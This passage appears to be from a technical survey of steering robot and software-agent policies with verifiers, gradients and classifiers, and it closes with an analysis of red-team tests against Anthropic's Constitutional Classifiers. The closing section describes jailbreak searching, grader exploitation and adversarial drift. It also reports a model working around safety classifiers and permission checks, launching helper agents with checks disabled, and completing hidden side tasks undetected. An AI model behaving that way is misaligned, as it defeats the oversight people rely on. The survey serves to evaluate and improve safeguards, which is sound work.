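| π0 with one random rephrasing | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| π0 retrained on rephrased instructions | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer-VLA | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Retrained π0 with CoVer-VLA | 65.5% | 62.0% |

Rephrasing helped little without a scorer to choose among the results. Steering also beat retraining on the same data, and combining the two worked best in familiar scenes.

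*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) also considers candidates that the policy did not propose. It adds eight preset motions to five samples from π0. The preset motions move the arm a short way in one of six directions, or open or close the gripper. A world model, trained to predict the effects of actions, generates the camera images that should follow each candidate, and a second model scores the progress they show. The robot had to pick up and place four objects unlike those in its training, with 20 attempts for each object.

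| Candidates | Chosen by | Successes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One policy sample | – | 19 |
| Five policy samples | Scorer | 34 |
| Eight preset motions | Scorer | 0 |
| Five policy samples and eight preset motions | Chance | 0 |
| Five policy samples and eight preset motions | Scorer | 53 |

The preset motions helped when, for instance, the gripper was close to an object but none of the policy's samples moved it into position. But with these motions among the candidates, choosing at random made the robot fail every time. Random choice did no harm in the eggplant test because every candidate came from the policy. Even with the scorer, some attempts failed because no candidate was useful, and others because different outcomes looked alike from the single camera. For one object, increasing the policy's samples from three to five helped, but going to seven added little.

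These methods vary widely in how long they take. V-GPS, drawing 50 samples from a small policy, took 1.6 times as long per step as the policy alone. For the larger policy π0.5, Kwok and colleagues report 63 milliseconds for one candidate and 453 for sixteen, with the scorer accounting for only 8 of the 453. Singhi and colleagues ran 96 model calls in parallel in 8 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for a single call. DREAMSTEER takes about 13 seconds for each steering decision, which is too slow for anything that moves quickly, although Cui and colleagues made little effort to speed it up.

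### Checking an agent's actions before they run

Language-model agents that operate software can often look up facts before they act, which gives a checker more to work with than a score for each option. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, use this in a system called BlackSwan. They tested it on AppWorld, where an agent handles a user's requests by writing code that operates nine simulated apps. Code that only reads information runs at once. Code that would change something has to wait while the model goes through three steps:

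1. It predicts what the action should achieve.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, before it looks at any new evidence.
3. It searches the apps for evidence of each problem, without changing anything.

A single confirmed problem blocks the action, and the model writes a replacement. Unresolved suspicions do not block it. Suppose a user asks the agent to split a dinner bill among the guests. The agent could confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who had cancelled by message. Searching for reasons the charge might be wrong is more likely to turn up that message.

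The table shows the share of tasks completed by agents built on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, with its extended reasoning switched on.

| Agent | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately (ReAct) | 72% | 58% |
| Looks for evidence in favour (ACCORD) | 79% | 64% |
| Looks for evidence against (BlackSwan) | 88% | 85% |

BlackSwan uses extra computation on every change it checks, but extra reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the result. With extended reasoning off, it still completed 81.5% of the challenge tasks, more than any of the other agents did with extended reasoning on.

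BlackSwan uses the same model to propose actions and check them, so it is not an external classifier. In VEGAS, an untrained copy of the policy's base model did not help as a verifier. BlackSwan's model is much larger, follows a procedure for finding faults, and can gather new facts, and any of these could explain why its checks helped. Gathering new facts might also improve separate classifiers, since most of those described so far score an action only from what the policy has already seen.

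### When steering spoils a run that would have succeeded

Every intervention can rescue a run that was going to fail or spoil one that was going to succeed. Let p be the base policy's success rate, r the share of failing runs that steering rescues, and h the share of successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is then

$$(1-p)\,r-p\,h$$

Suppose steering rescues 20% of failures and spoils 10% of successes. The same scorer then has opposite effects on weak and strong policies.

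| Success without steering | Rescued | Spoiled | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 3% | 41% |
| 60% | 8% | 6% | 62% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 83% |

When a policy already succeeds 90% of the time, steering helps only if r is more than nine times h. Many of the robot policies above failed more than half the time, so steering had more failures to fix than successes to spoil. Their gains are weak evidence that the same scorers would help a reliable policy.

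A change in success rate shows only the verifier's net effect. The rise from 65% to 71% on LangR could mean that the verifier prevented failure in 6% of runs and caused it in none, or that it prevented failure in 16% and caused it in 10%. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running the steered and unsteered agents from identical starting points, several times each if outcomes are random, and counting how many outcomes change in each direction.

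Success rates fell on some individual tasks. The trained verifier in VEGAS lowered success from 48% to 41% on EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by their appearance. In the tests by Kwok and colleagues, one random rephrasing cut success at stacking blocks from 17% to 1%.

A system can limit this damage by intervening less often. BlackSwan leaves read-only code alone and blocks a change only after it finds evidence of a problem. A robot could similarly keep the policy's first sample unless another candidate scores clearly higher, though it would then also miss some chances to replace a bad first sample.

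### From task success to constraints

Most of these studies measure task success rather than obedience to a constraint that conflicts with the task, though a few come closer to measuring that. In a separate DREAMSTEER test with several objects on the table, the robot went for the one named in the instruction in 45 of 80 attempts, up from 31 without steering. In AppWorld, agents are supposed to avoid unintended changes to the user's data. But in both cases, obeying is part of doing the task well, whereas an agent in MACHIAVELLI often has to give up points to avoid harm.

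The guarantee about single actions still holds when the scorer is a harm classifier, because it doesn't depend on what the scorer measures. If the classifier chose among a game agent's own samples, every move would be one that the agent might have made anyway. The classifier would probably still need to be trained on realistic mistakes and tested with the policy it will steer.

The gains in competence, however, depend on a scorer that, like the fairness critic, has information about the task. In the earlier example, action A is effective but harmful, B is effective and usually harmless, and C is useless but almost always harmless. If a harm classifier picks the most harmless of four samples, the chosen action works 81% of the time and breaks the constraint 30% of the time. With fifty samples, violations fall to 3%, but the action works only 8% of the time, because the samples nearly always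 include C and the classifier always prefers it. More samples usually helped the robots until the scorer's errors outweighed the benefit, but here they make the agent much less effective even though the classifier is perfectly accurate.

Robot policies learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so their samples often include a good movement. An agent trained only to collect points is not rewarded for avoiding harm, so its samples may not include an action that is both effective and harmless. In some MACHIAVELLI scenes, every candidate breaks the constraint, and selection still has to pick one. A system that must never break the constraint needs a fallback, such as stopping or asking a person, which the developer may have to add because the policy cannot propose it.

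## Experiments that push a robot policy with gradients

A gradient changes a movement while the policy is still generating it, so it can produce a movement that the policy never proposed, which choosing among the policy's own samples can't do. With the same scorer, gradients sometimes work much better than selection. They can also make the robot perform worse than it would with no steering, even when the score is an exact formula with no errors to exploit.

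### How a gradient enters a movement

Many robot policies are diffusion models or closely related flow models. They work like the image generators described earlier, but produce an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the policy plans again. In Guided Action Flow, the robot-arm system of Yang and colleagues, a chunk holds 50 movements of eight numbers each, seven for the joint angles and one for the gripper.

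A flow policy starts from pure noise at t = 1 and works down to a finished chunk at t = 0. In between, the half-formed chunk is a mixture:

$$x_t=t\cdot\text{noise}+(1-t)\cdot\text{action}$$

At each step, the policy uses the camera images and the half-formed chunk to predict a velocity v, the difference between the noise and the action. Moving the chunk a little way against v removes some of the noise. The same prediction gives an estimate of the finished chunk, $\hat a=x_t-t\,v$. Guided Action Flow computes the gradient g of a critic's score at that estimate and subtracts it from the velocity:

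$$v'=v-s\,g$$

The chunk moves against the velocity, so subtracting g from the velocity moves the chunk towards a higher score. The next step starts from the altered chunk. Yang and colleagues apply ten pushes per chunk, with s = 0.5, and cap the length of g at 1. A diffusion policy predicts the noise instead of a velocity, and steering adjusts that prediction in much the same way.

### How a push produces an off-manifold action

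Suppose a policy is trained on demonstrations that pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, equally often. Early in generation, the chunk is mostly noise and could still become either path. A small push to the right makes it become the right-hand path, and the remaining steps produce an ordinary path on that side. Late in generation, the chunk may already be a path to the left, and a 10 cm push to the right moves that path into the obstacle.

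When guidance pushes the robot somewhere no demonstration went, the action is off-manifold. As with images, the policy's next predictions are then unreliable, and the errors compound over the remaining steps. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) gives this as the reason strong guidance produces jerky or incoherent movements.

The errors can also compound from one chunk to the next, because the robot plans each new chunk from wherever the last one left it. Suppose, for illustration, that steering adds 1 cm of error per chunk. In familiar states, the policy might correct half of the existing error each time, so the total levels off at 2 cm. In unfamiliar states, the policy's poor predictions might instead increase the existing error by 20% each time, leaving the robot 26 cm off course after ten chunks.

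### Following the user against finishing the task

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (ITPS), measured how much steering damages a policy's competence. Their score is the distance between the robot's path and a point or line that a user supplies. A formula computes it, so any damage comes from the steering and not from a faulty classifier. They compared six strategies:

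- Random sampling runs the policy without steering.
- Output perturbation overwrites the start of the movement with the user's correction, and the policy continues from there.
- Post-hoc ranking draws a batch of paths and keeps the one closest to the user's input.
- Biased initialisation starts generation from a noisy copy of the user's input instead of pure noise.
- Guided diffusion adds the gradient at every denoising step.
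- Stochastic sampling also adds the gradient, but repeats each denoising step several times.

The first test used a simulated maze. The policy had learned only from paths that avoided the walls, but the sketches it had to follow could run through walls.

| Strategy | Distance from sketch (closest path) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.27 | 1% |
| Post-hoc ranking | 0.16 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | 0.16 | 2% |
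| Biased initialisation | 0.11 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 1% |

In this test, the base policy learned the constraint during training, and steering works against it. A harm classifier would instead steer the policy towards a constraint, but the maze test shows that steering towards one goal can weaken safe behaviour the policy had already learned.

A second test, with a simulated arm stacking blocks, shows when in the process the damage occurs. Users drew a path in virtual reality towards the block they wanted the arm to handle next.

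| Strategy | Went for the intended block | Completed the movement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc ranking | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Guided diffusion, first half of the steps only | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Guided diffusion, all steps | 86% | 15% | 15% |

Continuing the guidance through the second half of the steps raised obedience by three percentage points but lowered success by 69. The early steps largely determine which block the arm reaches for, and the late steps refine the exact path. With guidance throughout, the arm copied the curve of the user's sketch. When guidance stopped halfway, it reached the same block along a straight line like those in its training data.

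In the third test, users tried to make a real robot arm in a toy kitchen switch from the skill it was about to perform to another one.

| Strategy | Switched to the intended skill | Succeeded at whatever it did | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Guided diffusion, weak | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Moving the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

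Weak guidance did not make the robot follow the user's intent any better, and it made the robot somewhat less reliable. Moving the arm by hand nearly always conveyed what the user wanted, but it often left the arm in a position from which the policy could not continue. Stochastic sampling did best overall, but it failed 27% of the time, compared with 10% without steering.

### Why repeating each step allows a stronger push

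Guided diffusion pushes once at each noise level. Stochastic sampling pushes, estimates the finished path, adds noise back up to the same level and repeats the step. In the maze, it made four passes at each level. The fresh noise hides small distortions left by the push, while the general direction survives in the estimate. The policy can therefore use several passes to turn the pushed chunk into a plausible movement before the noise level drops and the details become fixed. In the obstacle example, a path stuck in the middle can move to one side during any of these passes, and the push makes the right side more likely.

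Wang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that guided diffusion roughly samples from the sum of the policy's and the user's distributions, whereas stochastic sampling approximates their product. Their description of guided diffusion is imprecise, because adding the two gradients already gives a product at each noise level, as it does with images. But the products at different levels are inconsistent with one another, so a chunk that suits one level may not suit the next. Stochastic sampling repeats the step at each level, which lets the chunk settle at that level.

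Stochastic sampling permits much stronger guidance than guided diffusion. In the maze, the ITPS experiments used a strength of 60 for stochastic sampling and 20 for guided diffusion. In the kitchen, they used 100 and 5. Raising the strength of guided diffusion in the kitchen produced incoherent paths without making the robot follow the user better.

Repeating passes multiplies the computation and doesn't help every policy. *PPGuide* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested four passes per step on eight simulated tasks, with two versions of the policy for each. Without guidance, the repeats lowered success in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by about three points on average across all 16. The researchers have no firm explanation. Developers would do well to test the repeats alone before adding a classifier.

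### Steering by predicted outcomes

Steering by distance to a point requires someone to specify where the arm should go. Du and Song's system, DynaGuide, instead uses pictures of how the scene should look afterwards. A separately trained dynamics model takes the current camera image and the partly generated chunk of movements, and predicts a compressed description of the later scene. The score is high if this prediction closely matches any of about twenty pictures of wanted outcomes, and low if it matches pictures of unwanted ones. The gradient of the score passes back through the dynamics model to the movements. Like a value classifier, DynaGuide scores movements by their predicted results.

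The main tests used a simulated desk with a drawer, a door, a switch and a button. DynaGuide produced the requested behaviour 70% of the time on average, 8.7 times as often as the unsteered policy. A goal-conditioned policy, which is trained to take a picture of the goal as an input, was nearly perfect on the same tasks.

Du and Song also tested poor goal pictures, in which the drawer or switch was in the desired position but everything else, including the robot, was randomised. The goal-conditioned policy succeeded less than 10% of the time with these pictures, and DynaGuide did 5.4 times as well. Du and Song think the goal-conditioned policy did badly because it received a combination of inputs it had never seen, whereas DynaGuide's policy and dynamics model each received familiar ones. In DynaGuide, the mismatch affected only the comparison between pictures, and using many pictures cancelled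 some of the error. The figures suggest that DynaGuide still failed about half the time or more.

In an experiment closer to enforcing a constraint, DynaGuide was given pictures of behaviour to avoid. It avoided that behaviour almost every time and made the robot do something else. Choosing among samples with the same dynamics model worked less well, because near an object every sample may lead to the same behaviour. To test rare behaviour, the researchers removed 99% of the examples of switching on a light from the policy's training data, and DynaGuide still got the robot to switch it on 40% of the time. These comparisons slightly favour the gradient method, because selection had only five samples to choose from.

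On a real arm, DynaGuide made an existing cup-handling policy take the cup of the requested colour 72.5% of the time. It also doubled how often the arm touched a computer mouse, which the policy had not been trained on, though the arm still went for the mug more often.

Two results match the image experiments. Success in simulation rose and then fell as guidance strength increased, and the dynamics model steered far less well if it had not been trained on noisy movements.

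### Setting the size of each push

Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026), in *VG-Steer*, steer a robot in an unfamiliar scene by copying the form of a movement that worked in a familiar one. The system retrieves a recording of a similar successful run. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, then picks the relationships that matter in each phase, such as the distance from gripper to cup, the angle of the hand or the opening of the gripper. The guidance loss measures how far a proposed chunk departs from the recording:

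$$L=\tfrac12\sum_{n}\sum_{t}w_n\,(d_{n,t}-d^{*}_{n,t})^2$$

Here $d_{n,t}$ is the value of relationship n at step t if the robot carries out the chunk, $d^{*}_{n,t}$ is its value in the recording, and $w_n$ is its weight. A known model of the arm converts movements into positions, so the gradient involves no learned critic.

Bucker and colleagues compare their method with VLS (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). In VLS, a vision-language model writes a short program that scores movements using key points on the objects. While the system pushes a batch of candidate chunks with the program's gradient, it also copies high-scoring candidates and drops low-scoring ones.

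The tests used LIBERO-Pro, which alters familiar simulated household tasks. The table shows average success with the policy π0.5 when object positions or the task itself had changed.

| Steering | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 26.3% |
| Gradient with a fixed step | 23.8% |
| Gradient with line search | 35.0% |
| Gradient with line search and normalisation (VG-Steer) | 37.5% |
| VLS, gradient only | 19.4% |
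| VLS, complete | 29.8% |

With a fixed step, the gradient made the robot perform slightly worse. The raw gradient's length bears little relation to how far the chunk should move, so some pushes overshoot and others do almost nothing. Most of the improvement comes from a line search, which tries different step lengths at each denoising step and uses the one with the lowest loss. Normalisation rescales the gradient to length one, so the search alone sets the size of the push. Its benefit is less certain, because the versions without it ran on fewer episodes, and on position changes it lowered success from 35.8% to 34.3%.

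VG-Steer's lead over the complete VLS is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report that VLS raised success on the same kinds of change from 23.7% to 36.8%, a larger gain than VG-Steer's. The table's lower figure for VLS comes from Bucker and colleagues' reproduction, which used a different copy of the base policy. VG-Steer's speed advantage is clearer. It takes 1.2 times as long per chunk as the policy alone, while the complete VLS takes about twenty times as long.

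### What the guard misses

VG-Steer's line search includes a guard that Bucker and colleagues call "do-no-harm". If no step length reduces the guidance loss, the system keeps the policy's own step. This prevents some bad pushes, but because the guard checks only that loss, it cannot detect when the recording is a poor model for the present scene, when the system has mistaken one object for another, or when the pushed chunk is unlike anything the policy has learned to denoise.

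The guard also offers little protection when the robot was already about to succeed. A good movement rarely matches the recording exactly, so a small enough step down a smooth loss will usually still reduce the loss. The guard therefore allows the system to push a correct movement towards a slightly different one.

As published, the procedure doesn't guarantee a lower loss after the whole step. The search measures the loss from the half-formed chunk without the policy's own step, but the sampler then adds both that step and the chosen push. Suppose the target is 4 cm away and the policy's own step would cover 3 cm. The search, starting from zero, chooses a push of 4 cm, so the chunk moves 7 cm in total and ends 3 cm past the target instead of 1 cm short. Later steps can correct this, but the guard doesn't prevent it.

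An appendix to *VG-Steer* gives results for changes that the base policy already handled well. The last column shows results with a real vision system in place of the simulator's perfect object labels.

| What changed | No steering | VG-Steer | VG-Steer with real vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 26.3% | 40.8% | 24.8% |
| Positions | 26.3% | 34.3% | 24.5% |
| Objects | 83.0% | 65.8% | 47.5% |
| Wording of the instruction | 92.3% | 75.0% | 55.3% |
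| Average | 56.9% | 53.9% | 38.0% |

Even with perfect labels, steering lowered the overall average success rate. Bucker and colleagues write that guidance can "slightly perturb" a correct movement, but it lowered success by about 17 percentage points on each of the two easier kinds of change. It must therefore have spoiled at least about a fifth of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and more if it also turned some failures into successes. The system already limits the damage by phasing in each relationship only as the gripper comes within 15 cm of the object, but it has no test for whether the scene is unfamiliar enough to need steering.

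The results were weaker with a second policy, GR00T N1.7. Average success on task and position changes rose from 9.9% to 11.8%, but the average over all four kinds of change fell from 46.4% to 40.0%.

### A real arm near and far from its training data

Bucker and colleagues also tested VG-Steer on a real robot arm that had learned to put cables in a bag from 28 demonstrations. The only recording available for guidance was one successful run by the same policy. They placed a cable at 48 positions and measured, in standard deviations, how far each was from the training positions.

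| Distance from training positions | No steering | VG-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| 2 to 4.5 | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 17 of 27 (63.0%) |
| Over 4.5 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |

Steering helped when the policy was already close to making the right movement. In the failed runs, guidance usually still brought the gripper over the cable, but the policy then failed to grasp it. A gradient can move the arm to a position where the policy has no experience, but the grasp still depends on the policy.

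The perfect score near the training data is weak evidence that steering does no harm. If steering caused 17% of runs that would otherwise succeed to fail, nine successes in a row would still happen about 19% of the time.

In a second test, a cable, a banana and a spoon lay on the table, and the instruction named one of them. The arm went for the wrong object in 11 of 24 trials without steering and in only one with it. Success at bagging the named object improved less than object choice did, from 33.3% to 62.5%, because the policy had never learned to handle a banana or a spoon.

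### Gradients from learned critics

A learned critic can capture things that are hard to write as a distance, such as whether a grip will hold. One early method, value-guided denoising, adds the gradient of a learned value function to each denoising step. Liu and colleagues object that this can reshape the policy to favour actions the critic scores highly. They argue that only the constraints of the situation should change the policy's behaviour.

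Guided Action Flow used a small critic trained on 40 recorded runs per task, and raised success on six tasks with a real arm from 60.0% to 82.5%. The corrections were tiny, typically 3% to 5% of the distance between two chunks that the policy might generate for the same scene, but their direction mattered. On three of the tasks, the critic's pushes raised success by 25.0 percentage points, while random pushes under the same size limit lowered it by 13.3. On two tasks, removing the camera images from the critic's inputs left the steered robot 21.3 points below the unsteered one, and removing the arm's joint positions left it 17.5 points below, even though the policy itself still received both inputs.

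*Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (Attarian, Vyse and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between gradients and selection. It uses one verifier for both, trained on the base policy's own successes and failures. On eleven simulated tasks that π0.5 did badly, the average success rate was 25.5% without steering, 56.3% using the verifier's top-scoring sample of ten, and 75.3% using its gradient.

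The ranking reversed when the verifier was trained on a different policy's runs. The next table shows results for passing a hammer between two simulated arms, with a verifier trained to classify runs as successes or failures. One policy had learned from people of mixed skill and the other from experts.

| Policy learned from | Verifier trained on | No steering | Best of ten | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
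| Mixed demonstrators | Its own runs | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| Mixed demonstrators | The other policy's runs | 57% | 54% | 14% |
| Experts | The other policy's runs | 81% | 79% | 28% |

Selection with an unsuitable verifier did little damage because every candidate still came from the policy, whereas the gradient could push actions outside the range the policy would produce. The damage also depended on the kind of verifier, and one that estimated the time until success lowered the same two policies' success rates only to 42% and 75%.

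Steering with gradients from a ready-made harm classifier may fail. Such a classifier has usually learned from labelled examples rather than from runs of the policy it will steer, and in that situation gradient steering failed while selection roughly maintained its performance.

Half-formed chunks are another source of unreliable gradients. Attarian and colleagues tried training their verifier on noisy movements, as Du and Song had, but it learned to ignore the movement and based its scores on the scene alone. They therefore scored the estimate of the finished chunk, as Guided Action Flow does. *QPILOTS* (2026) points out a weakness in this method, which is that the estimate averages everything the chunk might become. If a chunk could still pass an obstacle on either side, the average path goes through the obstacle, and the critic scores a collision that neither path would cause.

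One version of QPILOTS trains an extra network to draw several possible finished chunks and computes the gradient from all their scores. The method also scales each push to the size of the policy's own velocity and lowers the score where several critics disagree. It reached an average success rate of 90% on 50 simulated tasks. In those tests the critic kept learning from the steered robot's attempts, so new data could correct its mistakes, which can't happen with a fixed classifier.

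PPGuide aims to identify the moments that decided the outcome of a run. A first model learns to predict success or failure from whole runs, and the moments it weights most heavily become training examples for a second classifier. That classifier's gradient then pushes the robot away from movements associated with failure and, more gently, towards those associated with success. The push towards success is gentler because a strong one would distort ordinary movements to resemble, for instance, a final grasp. Across the 16 comparisons, changes in the success rate ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 12, with an average gain of about 5. These are the best results from a limited search over settings. The method needs a policy that sometimes succeeds, and it can wrongly link failure to an irrelevant feature that recurs in the recordings.

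CFGRL, as Attarian and colleagues describe it, instead trains a diffusion policy with classifier-free guidance, using an advantage function that estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual one. This removes the need for an external critic's gradient, but CFGRL can't add a new constraint to a finished policy because the guidance has to be built in during training.

### Learned and geometric signals in unfamiliar scenes

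Bucker and colleagues argue that learned critics tend to fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the policies they are supposed to correct. The hammer experiment offers some support, since a critic trained on the wrong data made performance much worse. But Guided Action Flow still worked fairly well under moderate changes. When Yang and colleagues altered the lighting or added a distracting object, steering raised success on three tasks from 34.2% to 49.2%. This gain of 15 percentage points was nearly as large as the 18-point gain on the same tasks under normal conditions.

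Geometric signals depend less on robot training data but more on vision. The distance between gripper and cup means the same thing in any room, but the system must find the cup to measure it. With real vision in simulation, VG-Steer lost its advantage and did slightly worse than the unsteered policy, even on the changes it was designed for. Steering with real vision helped the real arm, perhaps because its scenes contained only a few distinct objects. In replays of six recorded runs, the tracker found every object in every frame.

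Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct comparison, testing VLS against DynaGuide on the simulated desk with the same base policy. VLS succeeded 94% of the time with movable cubes and 87% with the drawer, door, switch and button, and beat earlier steering methods by 15 to 25 percentage points. The cubes changed position between trials, but the desk was familiar to both systems, so the test provides little evidence about which signal holds up better in a new place.

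## Red-team tests and deployed classifiers

In the experiments so far, nobody was trying to make the classifier fail. Steering can favour options that the classifier overrates, and a robot can drift into unfamiliar states, but the test inputs didn't change in response to the classifier. Users of a deployed language model learn from each refusal and try again. Its developers also keep retraining it, which changes the outputs the classifier judges. Both can cause adversarial drift, in which the cases a classifier receives shift over time towards those it gets wrong.

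### Why a good test result doesn't last

Users cause drift when they search for wordings that the classifier misses. Suppose a classifier catches 99.9% of the harmful requests in a fixed test set. Someone who tries 2,000 different wordings, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, has an 86% chance of finding at least one that works. They can then reuse it or share it, and the classifier's miss rate on their requests rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The test result was correct, but only for requests from people who weren't responding to this classifier.

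Training can cause drift even without hostile users. Suppose a policy produces 100 harmful outputs in every million, and the classifier catches 95 of them. The developer then trains the policy further and penalises whatever the classifier flags. If this removes only those 95, the policy still produces 5 harmful outputs per million, and the classifier catches none of them. It would still catch 95% of the harmful outputs in a test set made from the old policy. A policy trained against a fixed classifier tends to learn behaviour that the classifier scores well but a better judge would reject. Steering a policy with fixed weights avoids this problem until the developer next updates the policy.

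Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from monitoring staff use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check, or started helper agents with such checks switched off. Anthropic judged that the model did this to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. The figure covers only the cases that monitoring caught, and in separate tests the model was among the best Anthropic has seen at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

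### A veto on a capable model

The best-documented deployed classifiers are the Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model uses it to write many harmless and harmful examples for training the classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version, which uses two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. At every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, which makes it a value classifier. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

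This is a veto with a fallback, because the system can always refuse. Answers that stay below the threshold reach the user unchanged, so the classifier reduces competence only on flagged requests, whereas the weighted average in the text games affected every move.

The 2026 version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), evaluates the request and the answer together, in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input, checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. For that traffic, a weighted average of the two scores determines the outcome. The probe adds almost no computation because the language model has already computed the activations. But it ties the classifier to one policy, so a developer who retrains the policy would at least have to test the probe again.

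### The 2025 figures describe two systems

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic report that their classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. They measured refusals on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chat service, so the increase is about 19 extra refusals.

The paper's best-known result comes from a different system, a prototype. Anthropic tested whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards on nearly every forbidden question in a field. It recruited 405 outside red-teamers, people who attack a system so that its developer can fix it, and offered up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail a model without safeguards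 would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a usable product.

The classifiers behind the 0.38-point figure used a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested them on a fixed collection of jailbreak attempts, and they reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Sharma and colleagues showed that one system withstood human attackers and another was practical to deploy, but they didn't show both for any single system.

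The two accounts also differ on whether anyone found a universal jailbreak. In a later summary, Anthropic says that participants in its bounty programme found one. The paper reports none and traces one apparent success to a fault in the deployment software, so Anthropic may be counting that case or one from a later contest.

Even the human tests relied on an imperfect grader, a language model that checked each answer against a list of expected details. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful attackers had mainly exploited this grader, and that many of their high-scoring answers contained little useful information. The attackers were over-optimising against the grader, which probably made the classifiers look weaker than they were.

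### The 2026 figures

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compared four designs, again using outside red-teamers and cash rewards, this time with eight forbidden questions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Refusals in production |
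|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version flagged 0.050% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, during a shadow deployment in which it scored real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's summary describes the figure as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes all flags, including any that were correct. At most 0.050% of queries were therefore falsely flagged.

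Anthropic also presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, which overstates the new design's improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.38% figure is also a share of conversations, each of which can contain many queries.

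The saving in computation is much clearer. The final version's classifiers use 3.5% as much computation as the rebuilt 2025 design, and Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1% of the computation needed to run the language model.

### What production traffic can and can't show

Production traffic is good evidence of how a classifier affects ordinary users, because it contains their actual requests in realistic proportions. But a low average rate of wrong flags can hide a high rate for a few people. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of a set of easier chemistry questions but 26% of a graduate-level set. A research chemist might find the model unreliable even though someone who uses it to write emails would hardly notice the classifiers.

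The flag rate is almost no help in estimating how many harmful answers got through. Suppose 20 queries in every million are dangerous and the classifier raises 480 false alarms. If it catches all 20 dangerous queries, it flags 0.050% of traffic, and if it catches none, it flags 0.048%. Counting the misses requires another way to find them, and the violations that pass the classifier are often the hardest to notice by other means too.

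In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had used the model to produce truly dangerous content. The published statement doesn't include how likely the review was to detect such content, so it's hard to judge how reassuring this finding is.

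A shadow deployment also doesn't measure how users react to refusals. The new classifier didn't refuse anyone during the month, so nobody rephrased a question or looked for a way around it. The 0.05% figure therefore describes traffic before any change the classifier might cause.

### What a red-team rate can bound

The red-team rate measures how often an attempt found a serious weakness. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed once a weakness is known, since people can exploit the same weakness many times.

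Attempts also vary in how much work they take. The 198,000 attempts on the final version took an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two attempts a minute, so many were probably automated or small variations on earlier ones. The one high-risk vulnerability took about 30 hours to find, which is less than a week's work. That time is more useful than the rate of one in 198,000 to a developer who wants to know which attackers the system would stop.

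The tests produced too few discoveries to rank the designs with confidence. If the final version were exactly as vulnerable as the 2025 design, and attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The same comparison with the two-stage design without the probe gives about half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards, half of the questions and the model being protected between some of the tests.

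When red-teamers fail to find a jailbreak, that shows only that those people did not find one with the effort they made. No red-teamer in Anthropic's programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without the probe, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

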